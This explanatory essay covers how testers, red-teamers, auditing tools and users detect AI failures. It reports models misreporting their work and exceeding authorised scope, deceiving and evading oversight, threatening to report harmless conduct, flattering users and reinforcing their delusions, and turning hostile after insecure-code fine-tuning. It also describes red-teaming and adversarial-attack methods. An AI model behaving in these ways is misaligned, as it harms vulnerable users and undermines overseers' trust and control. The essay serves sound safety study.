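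OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, including deception and personality, as possible reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B test looked good. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight, add tests for sycophancy, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before its general release. It said it would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

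In September 2026 OpenAI did cancel a launch because of a model's behaviour. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, reports that GPT‑6.1 Astra had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within its authorised scope and one of how it reported what it had done. Since these were test results, the decision does not show whether testers' unease alone would now stop a launch.

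### What the testers detected and what they identified

A tester can detect that something is wrong without identifying what it is. According to OpenAI, the testers detected a real change but described it, if at all, as one of tone and style. That description was partly right, because flattery is partly a matter of tone, but it made the problem sound like one of taste. Managers have little reason to delay a launch because a model sounds different, but much more if it encourages people to act on impulse.

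Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, give the testers more credit. They interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the New York Times. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told them the team had thought the new version seemed off, saying it was too eager to keep the conversation going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. If these accounts are accurate, the testers had largely identified the fault.

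Both accounts may be partly true. Staff could have discussed sycophancy among themselves without raising it formally in the release review, and different testers may have noticed different things. Each account is also open to doubt. OpenAI's decision looks more excusable if nobody had named the problem, and the employees spoke after everyone had learned what was wrong, when it is easy to remember a vague unease as more specific than it was. Dated messages from the Slack channel could settle much of the disagreement, but neither account quotes any.

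The two accounts call for different remedies. If the testers only sensed that something was off, OpenAI needed a better way to turn that unease into a test, but if they had already named the problem, it mainly needed to listen to them.

Sycophancy was not a new type of failure. A researcher had described the risk in 2021, and Anthropic had developed an evaluation for it in 2022. OpenAI apparently failed to realise how badly its newest version was affected. The case is therefore good evidence that experienced testers can notice a fault that a company's tests do not cover, but weaker evidence that they can discover a kind of fault that nobody has thought of.

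It also can't show how often such feelings are right. People know about these testers' unease because the launch went wrong, and OpenAI has not said how testers felt about the earlier updates. Managers could have learned nothing from hearing that this update felt slightly off if testers had said the same about every earlier one, but the remark would have been much stronger evidence if they had said it only this time.

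Lambert's experience suggests that false alarms could be common. He writes that weird models are a normal part of AI development and that it can be very hard to work out what is off about one. Testers can end up trying to convince themselves that a model is good or bad. For example, many programmers thought Claude 3.7 was worse than the version before it because of its hallucinations and odd behaviour, but Lambert considers its behavioural problems minor. To measure its testers' accuracy, a company would have to record their impressions before every launch and compare them with what happened later, or plant faults for them to find.

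The testers may also have had a poor standard of comparison. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the version that OpenAI restored dated from late March and was itself too sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had complained about "the last couple of" updates. Anyone who compared the April version with the one it replaced was using an already flattering model as the baseline, which could help explain why the new one seemed only slightly off.

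An earlier episode at OpenAI shows how a reasonable worry can be about the wrong cause. In 2024 the company gave outside red-teamers early access to a more humanlike voice for ChatGPT. The testers thanked the chatbot more often than before and told it "I'll miss you" when the testing ended. The voice feature prompted OpenAI's first study of how ChatGPT affects users' emotional well-being, conducted with researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The study team analysed survey responses from more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people for a month.

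Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the voice made no difference, but that the heaviest users of ChatGPT fared worst on average, both mentally and socially. This does not prove that heavy use harmed them, since people who are already lonely may talk to a chatbot more. But a company that had checked only the voice would have missed the link. The clue in the testing came from the red-teamers' behaviour, so an organisation that reads only its testers' written reports could overlook such a sign.

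### How red-teamers explore a model

Hands-on testers usually judge whether a new version is good enough to release, while red-teamers try to make a model fail. In *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, the first detailed study of how red-teamers work, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) describe an activity closer to play than to formal inspection. They interviewed 28 people in the weeks after ChatGPT's release and asked them to demonstrate their work where possible. The interviewees included researchers, programmers, an artist and someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm. Most were attacking models in their own time, and they had no agreed name for the activity. "Prompt engineering" was the most common term, but others called it alchemy or spellcasting.

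Curiosity was a major motive. One participant would wonder whether a model would do a certain thing, and then get caught up in an hour or two of trial and error they hadn't really meant to start. Participants often changed their goal after an unexpected reply. A participant who couldn't get a model to write a fight scene between two fictional characters asked instead for a story in which the characters discussed their feelings, and found it more entertaining than the fight would have been.

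The researchers compare this with reflection-in-action, Donald Schön's term for how professionals explore, try out moves and test hypotheses all at once, without planning the whole inquiry in advance. An odd reply can therefore become the next thing a tester investigates.

Some failures turned up without anyone trying to provoke them. One participant was trying out a model meant to act as a counsellor and described some ordinary problems, "nothing crazy". The model replied that the participant should probably commit suicide.

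Intuition also played a part. A participant who claimed "a fair amount of intuition" meant being able to make snap judgments about what a model could do and which approach would work on it. This is not quite the kind of intuition a doctor has about a patient. Red-teamers get quick feedback on such guesses because the model either does what they want or does not, whereas a feeling that a model is untrustworthy is much harder to check. The feedback could also go out of date, because developers kept changing their models during the study and an approach that worked one week might fail the next. Inie and colleagues did not measure how accurate anybody's intuition was.

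Red-teamers learned a great deal from one another. One participant described perhaps a dozen active people on Twitter who adopted and developed each other's ideas in group chats. Professionals relied on this community too. When one professional team turned from older kinds of AI to language models, it "went back to square one" and did what Twitter users had been doing for months. Sharing can quickly get many more people looking at one person's odd observation, but it could also narrow the search if everyone starts with already popular examples.

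Most participants had no structured way to record what they had tried or how the model had replied, and many thought they should have one. One described their records as "kind of a jumbled mess". This makes failures hard for others to reproduce. It also means that red-teamers tend to remember the hunches that proved right and have no count of the rest, much like the Dutch GP who was proud of spotting a heart attack.

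Making a model misbehave can also give a misleading impression of the danger. One professional could not think of a model that the team had failed to provoke. This shows that failures are possible, but it is little evidence of how often ordinary users will encounter them. Inie and colleagues point out that a person who spends twenty turns goading a model into offensive language is unlikely to be shocked by it. But if the model reveals private information, the risk is serious no matter how many turns it took.

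Another participant worried that as models improve, false statements could become so rare that people forget what they look like and stop looking for them. This was only a prediction, but it agrees with the results of experiments on rare targets in baggage searches and mammograms.

The study describes people who were prominent in online discussions during one unusual winter. Nearly all were men, because the researchers approached twelve people who were not men and only four agreed to an interview. Professional teams today probably work in a more organised way.

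### When the categories come first

Some red-teaming is already much more systematic. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues interviewed 22 people who build or reuse red-teaming datasets, which are collections of prompts or conversations designed to bring out harmful replies. Fifteen were PhD students and all had a background in computer science, so the results may not apply to teams inside AI companies.

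Twenty of the 22 saw red-teaming as a search through an enormous space of possible inputs. They valued a high rate of successful attacks, wide coverage and variety. The other two treated it more like a sorting task, aiming to detect replies in a known category such as hate speech.

In both approaches, someone has to decide what counts as harm, and many participants relied on earlier work for that decision. Ten of them reused existing datasets, often because few others were available or because they wanted a fair comparison with earlier papers. They usually kept the datasets' categories too. One participant found that a dataset with more than 100 harmful actions consisted mostly of rewordings of the same ones, so a model could pass many tests that all check for much the same problem.

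Of two participants who worked from people's conversations with models, one chose 22 categories before testing began, while the other first read what users had tried to do and then grouped it into six types. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues conclude that preset categories make the work more systematic but can miss unexpected harms. Categories drawn from the conversations can capture such harms but depend more on the judgment of whoever does the sorting.

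Nineteen of the 22 participants tested a single question and reply at a time, which is convenient but can also miss faults that develop over a conversation. One excited reply to a business idea may be harmless, but fifty in a row could persuade someone to give up a job. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues cite a study in which some models were 71% more vulnerable to attack after five turns in English.

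Most participants also had no particular user in mind, and none had worked with experts outside computer science on red-teaming. One participant gave an example of what this can miss. The reply "that's a good question" is normal in English but sounds strange in Korean, so a Korean speaker might immediately notice a problem that an English-speaking tester would not. Another participant found a difference between languages by asking a model in both English and Chinese whether using a phone for a long time would affect their eyesight. The English answer was a harsh and sarcastic warning, while the Chinese one dismissed the worry and encouraged them to carry on.

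Even in these more automated projects, people still looked at replies informally. One participant read samples to get "a feeling of how the model is actually behaving" and changed the attack program as a result. Another read replies to find patterns before writing instructions for an AI model that would judge the rest. Such reading lets people add unexpected faults to a system that otherwise counts only expected ones, but only if they are willing to change its categories.

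### An off-topic question and emergent misalignment

Sometimes a researcher finds a new failure while studying something else. In late 2024 Jan Betley and colleagues at Truthful AI, a nonprofit research group, were investigating whether models can describe their own behaviour. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), they had already trained a model on examples of risky choices. When they asked it to describe its approach to decisions, it used words such as "bold" and "risk-seeking", although the training data never mentioned risk.

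They then tried the same idea with computer code. They fine-tuned GPT‑4o, which means they gave the finished model extra training on a narrow task. The training set had 6,000 programming requests, each with an answer that contained a security weakness, and nothing in it labelled the code as insecure. Afterwards they tested whether the model could report that it now wrote insecure code. It seemed able to, since it rated the security of its code at 15 out of 100.

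Betley writes in *Finding Emergent Misalignment* that he was trying out the model informally when he asked it how aligned it was with human values. The question had nothing to do with the purpose of the experiment, and he still does not know why he asked it. To his surprise, the model gave itself a much lower score than the original GPT‑4o did.

He mentioned this to his wife, the computer scientist Anna Sztyber-Betley, who suggested asking the model for a napalm recipe. It refused. They then asked for its thoughts on humans and AI, and after some attempts it gave a clearly hostile answer. In later tests, models trained this way wrote that AI should enslave humans and gave dangerous advice in response to ordinary questions. The researchers called this "emergent misalignment" because narrow training on bad code had produced harmful behaviour in unrelated areas.

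The first clue resembles the failed expectations that warned firefighters and nurses. Betley did not expect the model to describe itself as misaligned, and he treated the surprise as something to explain. The low score could have meant that models of this type tend to underrate themselves or to agree with a suspicious questioner, but the original model scored much higher on the same question, which made both explanations less likely.

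A concern about a model can still be valid after a test finds no problem, because the test may have looked for the wrong fault. When a model trained on insecure code refused to give a napalm recipe, the inquiry could easily have ended. The request was a sensible test for one kind of misalignment, a willingness to help with dangerous requests. The actual fault was that the models gave malicious answers to innocent questions. Quanta Magazine reports that they did so much more often than models trained not to refuse harmful requests, which the researchers later used for comparison.

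Chance also played a large part. In their later tests, the final wording of the question about humans and AI produced a misaligned answer only about 5% of the time. If that rate had applied to the first attempts, the chance of seeing at least one such answer in n tries would have been:

1 − 0.95ⁿ

The chance is about 40% with 10 tries and 64% with 20, and it takes 45 tries to reach 90%. Betley doesn't remember the wording he first used, so the real chance may have been higher, but he is certain he did not ask 100 times.

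He lists several other points at which the team could have missed the discovery. An earlier version of their paper was good enough to publish, and they ran more experiments only because they decided to strengthen it. OpenAI's checks rejected the insecure-code training data the first time, and Betley could have given up. The effect was very weak with 2,000 training examples instead of 6,000. Sztyber-Betley might not have suggested testing the model's claim. The effect was also weaker in the open models they tried, and in the smaller GPT‑4o mini it appeared only when the researchers asked for code.

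Betley concludes that the team was very lucky, and wonders how many other researchers come close to something interesting and miss it. Nobody can count those misses, and his story, like the fire captain's, is a success told afterwards, so it can't show how often an odd reply is worth pursuing. It does suggest that researchers need some spare time to ask questions outside their plan, because every step after the first low score departed from the original experiment.

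The original discovery depended on a rare answer, but once the phenomenon had a name, other groups could look for it deliberately. They soon found stronger examples and could produce the same kind of failure easily. Researchers at Imperial College London fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme sports, and these models gave malicious answers about 40% of the time, compared with 5.9% for the original insecure-code model on a large set of questions. OpenAI's researchers linked the behaviour to "personas" that a model picks up in its early training, and found that further fine-tuning could reverse it.

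### People and automated search

A program could have asked Betley's question thousands of times. Automated search works best where a computer can check with certainty whether it has found a failure, as in the board game Go. By the early 2020s the best Go programs were much stronger than any professional player. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a new program solely to beat one of them, KataGo. The new program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength. Even amateurs could beat the new program, but it had learned to lead KataGo into serious blunders.

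Expert players had studied such programs for years without finding this weakness. They probably had little reason to try the winning moves, since these would look foolish against a sensible opponent. The search program had no standard of good play to rule those moves out. But once people saw the weakness, they could understand it, and a strong player could exploit it without a computer's help.

The weakness proved hard to remove even after researchers had found and described it. Tseng and colleagues tested three kinds of defence in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). Some protected the programs against the known attacks, but newly trained attackers overcame every defence, mostly by using variations of the same weakness.

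A chatbot conversation has no final score, so an automated search needs another way to recognise failures. Petri, an auditing tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, uses AI models for this. A researcher writes a short description of a situation or behaviour. One AI model then acts out the situation with the model under test, often over many turns, and another scores the conversation on a list of possible problems. The researcher can then read the conversations with the most worrying scores.

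In a first trial, Anthropic used 111 such descriptions to test 14 leading models. The tool found deception and attempts to escape oversight, among other problems. It also found that some models would try to report a company for supposed wrongdoing that was plainly harmless, such as putting sugar in sweets. A person could have invented this situation but would have needed far longer to test many variations of it on every model.

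The tool still depends on a person's ideas, both for the descriptions that determine where the search starts and for the list of problems that affects which conversations anybody reads. The AI auditor can depart from its instructions and find something new, but a fault that gets a low score on every item in the list may go unnoticed among thousands of transcripts.

AI judges can be unreliable even at detecting known failures. One participant interviewed by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues found that a judge could give the same prompt different scores at different times. Replies that began with a refusal and then gave the harmful answer anyway also caused problems. Participants used automated judges mainly because they had too much to read; one had run a competition that produced more than two million conversations. Participants generally trusted human judgment more, but those who used human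 judges mostly had no particular criteria for choosing them.

Researchers can start their search from real conversations, as in OpenAI's deployment simulation, so that it depends less on somebody's idea of what might go wrong. But OpenAI's researchers found only one new kind of misbehaviour this way.

Automated tools would probably have helped in both of the main cases from 2025. In the GPT‑4o case, the idea for the test already existed. If somebody at OpenAI had made it part of the release process, a tool could have presented the new version with thousands of bad plans and counted how often it praised them. In the emergent misalignment case, repeated questions would have exposed the hostile answers quickly, but nobody had a reason to ask a model trained to write bad code about its view of humanity until Betley's low score.

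## How users notice failures after release

Testers and automated tools cover only a small sample of the ways people will use a model. After release, millions of people use it for their own purposes, and some notice faults that every earlier check missed. Users are much less helpful in finding faults they enjoy, and in several well-documented cases they correctly noticed a problem but guessed the wrong cause.

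### Why users meet failures that testers miss

The simplest reason is numbers. Suppose a failure occurs in 1 of every 100,000 conversations and a company runs 2,000 test conversations before launch. The chance that the failure appears at least once is:

1 − 0.99999²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 2%

The same failure should occur about ten times in a million real conversations. The company would need roughly 300,000 test conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

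This calculation assumes that test conversations resemble real ones, and they often don't. If the failure occurs only after several hundred messages, 2,000 short tests cannot expose it. But users may not recognize the failure either, because ten occurrences in a million conversations may mean that ten strangers each see one odd reply. If one in 100 of these users reports it, the company can expect one report for every ten million conversations.

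Users also know things that testers don't. According to *WeAudit* (2025), users often find harmful biases in image generators that expert auditors miss. *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* (2026) credits users and communities with exposing stereotyped images of non-Western cultures. People who grew up in a culture know what its streets and clothes look like, so they can recognise a caricature that seems fine to an outsider.

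Some users also talk to chatbots for much longer than any tester is likely to talk to one model before launch. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, studied 19 people whose use of chatbots had reportedly harmed them psychologically. Their logs contained 391,562 messages, or about 20,600 per person. Romantic declarations and claims by the chatbot to be sentient were much more common in the longer conversations.

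Finally, users have something at stake. A tester can read plausible code and move on, but a user who runs it soon finds out whether it works. When faults have quick consequences, users therefore get the clear feedback that Kahneman and Klein consider necessary for reliable intuition.

### From one oddity to a shared account

In an algorithm audit, people give a system many inputs and observe the outputs to work out how it behaves. In *Everyday Algorithm Auditing*, Shen, DeVos and colleagues (2021) pointed out that ordinary users also do this in their daily use. They argued that users, even those who know nothing about the underlying algorithms, can expose harmful behaviour that organised audits miss.

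In a well-known example from 2020, a white Twitter user posted a picture of himself and a Black colleague and noticed that the site's automatic preview showed only him. Other people then posted tall images with a white face at one end and a Black face at the other, swapping the positions and changing details such as the colour of a tie to rule out other explanations. Twitter's own tests later found only a modest preference for white faces, but the company largely gave up automatic cropping. In 2021 it invited users to look for further biases in the algorithm, which *WeAudit* describes as the company's first "algorithmic bias bounty".

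The first user had only a surprising picture. Other people's examples showed that it was more than a coincidence, and their variations narrowed down the cause. *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022) describes how researchers then ran behavioural studies to find out why users are so effective at this, both alone and together. In that work, Alicia DeVos and colleagues found that people's own experiences of bias strongly influenced where they looked and how they interpreted the results. Discussing the results with others also helped a great deal.

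Shared examples are better evidence that a fault exists than of how common it is, because people pass on the most striking ones.

Chatbots make this kind of collective testing harder. Anyone could upload the same picture to Twitter and see much the same crop, but a chatbot may answer the same question differently each time, and its answer may also depend on stored information about the user. *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* argues that existing audits can miss harms that arise from how people interact with these personalised systems. If a chatbot has become more admiring over months of private conversation, its user can show a stranger the latest reply, but the stranger can't easily reproduce it.

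### When Claude's answers got worse

In August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models began to complain that the answers were getting worse. By the end of the month, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, developers were sharing examples of broken or contradictory output on Reddit, X and YouTube. Some suspected that Anthropic had quietly changed the model or was deliberately holding back its quality.

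*A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), a condensed copy of Anthropic's report, describes three separate bugs that the company eventually found. From 5 August, one bug sent requests for the Claude Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for a different version of the service, at first affecting about 0.8% of the model's requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers greatly increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, the company's coding tool, had at least one message go to the wrong server.

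The second bug occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third sometimes made the system drop the most probable next word from consideration. It came and went depending on unrelated operations, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

Anthropic's evaluations did not show the decline that users were reporting. The company says this was partly because "Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes" (quoted in Simon Willison's *Anthropic: A postmortem of three recent issues*). A user watching the model work might still notice those mistakes.

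Averages can hide such a fault too. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of getting each question right on a 500-question test, and a bug spoils a tenth of the otherwise correct answers among the requests it affects. The expected score falls by less than 0.1 percentage points if the bug affects 0.8% of requests, and by about 1.4 points if it affects 16%. Even the larger drop would be easy to dismiss, because chance alone typically moves the score by about 1.3 points from one run to the next.

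Anthropic's privacy rules also limited when engineers could read conversations, especially those that users had not submitted as feedback. The rules protect users, but they made it harder to find examples of the fault. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, staff did not immediately connect them with the traffic change. In its public log of the incident, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic thanked users for detailed reports that helped it identify and isolate the bugs.

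The users were right about the decline but apparently wrong about the reason, since Anthropic says it never reduces quality because of demand or server load. Anyone assessing such a complaint should therefore consider what the user observed separately from the user's explanation, because a user with a far-fetched theory about the company's motives may still be right that the code is broken.

A similar episode followed in spring 2026, this time mainly in Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces it to three product changes.

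| Change | Dates in 2026 | What went wrong | Why it got through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default | 4 March to 7 April | The tool felt less intelligent | Tests showed slightly lower intelligence, which Anthropic accepted in return for speed |
| A bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | The tool became forgetful and repetitive | It occurred only after a session had been idle for over an hour, and two unrelated changes hid it from staff |
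| An instruction to write less | 16 to 20 April | The quality of code fell | Weeks of internal testing had shown no decline |

The first change differs from the others because Anthropic made the trade-off knowingly and told users about it in the product, but it misjudged how much they would mind. For the third change, a broader set of evaluations eventually showed a 3% drop, which Anthropic might have caught before release if it had run them earlier.

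The second is the most instructive for anyone who relies on staff to notice problems. It got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test, and internal use of the product. Many staff were using a version meant for testing new features, so their experience differed slightly from the public's. Anthropic has since promised that more of them will use the exact public version.

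Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March, but at first it could not reproduce the problems through internal use or its evaluations. Fortune (2026) reports that several users said they had cancelled their subscriptions in the meantime, and that others felt "gaslit" by the company's response. Anthropic eventually credited the people who had used its feedback command or posted specific examples that others could reproduce.

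OpenAI recognised the problem with GPT‑4o within days, whereas each of these episodes lasted a month or more. One likely reason is that GPT‑4o changed in much the same way for everybody, so users made similar complaints. At Anthropic, different faults affected different people at different times. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) notes that the symptoms depended on when people used the tool and which features they relied on. Complaints about three overlapping faults can look random even when most of them are accurate.

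Both accounts come from the company responsible, and they describe complaints that turned out to be justified, so they can't show what share of all such complaints are justified.

### Complaints without a matching change

Users also complain of a decline when the developer has not changed the model. In late 2023 many people said GPT‑4 had become lazy, for example by leaving parts of a program for them to write. OpenAI replied in December that it had not updated the model since 11 November. One popular theory was that the model had learned from its training data that people do less work in December. A developer's experiment seemed to support this, but others could not reproduce the result. In January 2024 OpenAI released a version intended to reduce the laziness, so users may have noticed a real fault and been wrong only about when it began.

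Chance alone can also convince people that a model has become worse. Suppose one in ten of a model's answers is poor, and 100,000 people each give it 20 tasks a day. Each person gets two poor answers a day on average, but on any given day about 4,300 people (4.3%) will get five or more. To them, the model will seem to have become far worse overnight. Some will post about it, while those who had an unusually good day probably won't. Other users may then start to pay attention to mistakes they would previously have ignored.

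Users may also give a model harder tasks as they come to trust it, and it will then fail more often even though it has not changed.

Real and apparent declines can occur at the same time. In 2025 the routing bug affected fewer than 0.0004% of requests made through Google Cloud, and the other two bugs did not affect that service. A Google Cloud customer who complained that Claude had suddenly got worse was therefore probably noticing ordinary variation, though a Claude Code user might have made the same complaint about a real fault. In March 2026 Anthropic likewise found the first reports hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback.

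The pattern of complaints can help show whether a fault is real. If it is, complaints may cluster around a date, a product version or a service, and people who use an unaffected version should have no more trouble than usual. Saved prompts and answers also help, since users' memories of how good a model used to be are unreliable.

But a company that looks for a fault and finds none may have looked in the wrong place. Staff could not reproduce the 2026 bug even though it was already affecting customers. In 2025 Anthropic could not confirm that the third bug affected Sonnet 4, but reversed the relevant change as a precaution. That is reasonable when a change is easy to undo and the complaints are credible.

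### A psychiatrist's warning about delusions

Some failures harm people even though the answers don't look broken. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a psychiatrist at Aarhus University in Denmark, was one of the first to warn that chatbots could be risky for people prone to delusions, which are false beliefs that persist despite contrary evidence. Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots* describes how he experimented with ChatGPT and had a "gut feeling" about this risk.

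He published the concern in an August 2023 editorial in *Schizophrenia Bulletin*. According to PsyPost, he argued that a conversation with a chatbot feels human even though the user knows the chatbot is a machine, and that this conflict could trigger psychosis in people already prone to it. Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality, often with delusions or hallucinations.

Østergaard also objects to chatbots' sycophancy, which he attributes to developers' use of user feedback. A person who is developing a delusion needs somebody to guide them back to reality, but a sycophantic chatbot may agree with them instead. A psychiatrist is well placed to recognise this danger, because seeing it depends more on knowing how delusions develop than on knowing how language models work. A general tester might consider the chatbot's agreement kind and supportive.

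Østergaard has since heard from many chatbot users and especially from their relatives. Clinicians have also begun to publish cases. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old woman who came to believe she could communicate with her dead brother through ChatGPT. She had also been short of sleep and was taking a prescribed stimulant, and either might have contributed.

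In another case, which Østergaard helped write up, a Danish man in his twenties had no personal or family history of mental illness. He gave ChatGPT about 200 pages of his diary and asked for a psychological assessment. Over several weeks of intense use, he came to believe he belonged to a secret resistance movement and could protect Europe from American tariffs by predicting the stock market. ChatGPT consistently encouraged these beliefs and urged him to keep them from people who would not understand.

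His family eventually took him to a psychiatric emergency department. He mentioned ChatGPT there, but nobody asked more about it. About six months after his discharge, he read a newspaper article about chatbots and delusions and contacted the journalist. His psychiatrist read the conversations only after that. Hospital staff had not recognised the problem, probably because few of them yet had reason to think a chatbot was relevant.

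In the chat logs that Moore and colleagues collected, more than 80% of the chatbot's messages showed signs of sycophancy, and about 21% misrepresented the chatbot as sentient. When users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged them in a third of cases. But the researchers recruited people who reported harm and left out logs that showed no delusions. Without a comparison group, the figures can't show whether sycophancy was more common in these conversations than in ordinary ones.

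Controlled tests avoid some of these problems by giving a chatbot the same prompts each time. JAMA Network's *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* reports that all three versions of ChatGPT tested had high rates of inappropriate or only partly appropriate replies. This supports Østergaard's view of how chatbots behave, but doesn't directly support his view of how that behaviour affects people.

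### What remains unproved about cause

Østergaard's group screened the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in Denmark and found 38 whose use of chatbots seemed to have harmed their mental health (Aarhus University, *New research*). In the United States, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues searched the records of 215,712 patients who received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center and found 28 cases of psychosis that chatbot use had apparently worsened (*Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, 2026).

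The American researchers sorted their 28 cases by the chatbot's role, using categories that the psychiatrist John Torous and two co-authors had proposed. In 18 cases, the chatbot amplified existing symptoms. In six, it was the object of the delusion, as when a patient believes that a chatbot has special powers. Only three cases fitted the "catalyst" category, in which a chatbot sets off new symptoms in a previously healthy person. One case fitted none.

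In 17 of the 28 cases, the patient was having a first episode of psychosis, compared with 3 of the 17 patients whose records mentioned harmless use of AI. The chatbot did not necessarily start these episodes, since early symptoms often precede treatment. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people in this early phase may be particularly vulnerable.

The researchers also point out that 24 of the 28 cases were recorded after the release of GPT‑4o, a model known for sycophancy. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because about 57% of the study period came after that release, so more than half of the cases would be expected after it even at a constant rate. Chatbot use was also growing, and clinicians were becoming more likely to ask about it. The researchers acknowledge that their design can't establish cause.

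Another obstacle is that illness may lead to heavy chatbot use, rather than the reverse. *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences* reports a survey in which people at elevated risk of psychosis had more than twice the odds of using AI several times a day, but were no more likely than others to have ever tried it. A sleepless person early in an illness might talk to a chatbot all night, and the chatbot might then make the illness worse. It would be very hard to separate these effects using records written weeks later.

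Specialists have had conflicting impressions. In Harvard's *What to make of 'AI psychosis'?* (2026), Torous says the news reports led him to expect a wave of patients in his clinic, but it never came. He thinks chatbots are very rarely the catalyst, and warns that press reports may leave out medical details such as a family history of schizophrenia. The Vanderbilt clinicians, by contrast, searched their records because they had seen a rise in patients with AI-related delusions, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026).

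Both impressions are compatible with a rare problem. The Vanderbilt rate is 0.013%, or about one patient in 7,700. At that rate, a psychiatrist who saw 1,000 patients over the whole study period would have only about a 12% chance of seeing a case, so not having seen one is weak evidence that the problem doesn't exist. A hospital with hundreds of thousands of patients can expect to find some cases.

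The true rate could be considerably higher, because the records include only cases where a patient mentioned a chatbot and somebody wrote it down. Bergson and colleagues say their estimate agrees with figures from OpenAI, which found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of its weekly users and 0.01% of messages. But the figures are not directly comparable, because OpenAI's include people who would have had symptoms anyway, and the Vanderbilt figure is a share of psychiatric patients over more than three years.

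The evidence now strongly supports the narrower part of Østergaard's warning, that chatbots can reinforce delusions. Researchers have not yet established how often chatbots make an illness worse than it would otherwise have been, or whether they can cause psychosis in someone who would have stayed well. Østergaard has called for detailed case reports, interviews with patients, and experiments that measure how conversations with chatbots affect people's thoughts and mood. He is "quite certain" of a causal link, but considers his own opinion "quite uninteresting" until researchers have tested it.

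### Faults that users do not report

Users are most helpful for finding faults that annoy them. A programmer whose tool keeps forgetting its task has good reason to complain, although many people will just try again or switch to another product. Even after Anthropic added notices about the reduced reasoning in Claude Code, most users left the setting as it was, but this did not show that they were satisfied.

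Users may reward a fault they find pleasant. The Danish patient later said that ChatGPT had made him feel very special. Moore and colleagues found that messages expressing romantic interest or friendship tended to precede much longer conversations, which a company could take as a sign of satisfaction. Ratings carry the same risk, as OpenAI found when it used them to train GPT‑4o. Training on user approval can therefore strengthen a fault while reducing complaints about it.

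Reading ordinary conversations may not solve this. *DelusionEval* (2026) argues that existing collections of general chats do not capture the long conversations and emotional dynamics typical of vulnerable users. A person who believes a delusion is also in a poor position to report it. In many of these cases, relatives noticed the change first, but they had not seen the conversations, and only the user has access to the chatbot's feedback buttons.

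## Turning a vague concern into a test

A concern about an AI model is often too vague to test. If a tester says only that a new model feels off, colleagues don't know which prompts to try or what to measure. Asking why it feels off doesn't always help, because the tester may not know or may give a plausible reason that has little to do with the real one.

### Why asking "why" can mislead

In their classic review *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments. In one of their best-known examples, summarised in lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, passers-by judged the quality of several items of clothing laid out in a row and chose the item on the far right much too often. When the researchers asked why, nobody mentioned its position. People gave various other reasons, and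 virtually everyone denied that position could have mattered.

Philosophers still disagree about what this experiment shows. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that people who cite it as proof that introspection is untrustworthy are mistaken about what introspection is supposed to reveal. The shoppers may well have been right about what they saw and thought, and wrong only about what caused their choice.

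A tester who has to explain a concern might say that a new model's replies are too long, because length is easy to see, when the tester was reacting to the model's failure to object to a bad plan. The developers could then shorten the replies and believe they had solved the problem. They can reduce this risk by asking what the tester saw and expected, and treating any explanation as a guess.

### The critical decision method

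Klein and his colleagues developed an interview technique for this purpose, the critical decision method, while studying fire officers. The interviewer asks about one real event and goes over it several times in increasing detail. *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making* (Klein and MacGregor, 1988) explains the reasoning behind the method, and *Supporting Domain Characterization in Visualization Design Studies With the Critical Decision Method* (Cibulski, Dimara and colleagues) describes it in five stages.

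1. The expert chooses an incident in which experience mattered, so that a novice might have acted differently. A case that the expert handled by following a written procedure is a poor choice.
2. The expert tells the story from beginning to end. The interviewer interrupts only for minor clarifications.
3. The interviewer arranges the events and the expert's thoughts on a timeline, then retells the story so that the expert can correct it and fill in gaps.
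4. The interviewer picks out the decision points, where the expert could have understood the situation differently or done something else.
5. The interviewer asks detailed questions about each decision point. These cover what the expert could see and hear, what they were trying to achieve, which earlier cases came to mind and what information they lacked. Other questions are hypothetical, such as what a less experienced person might have done.

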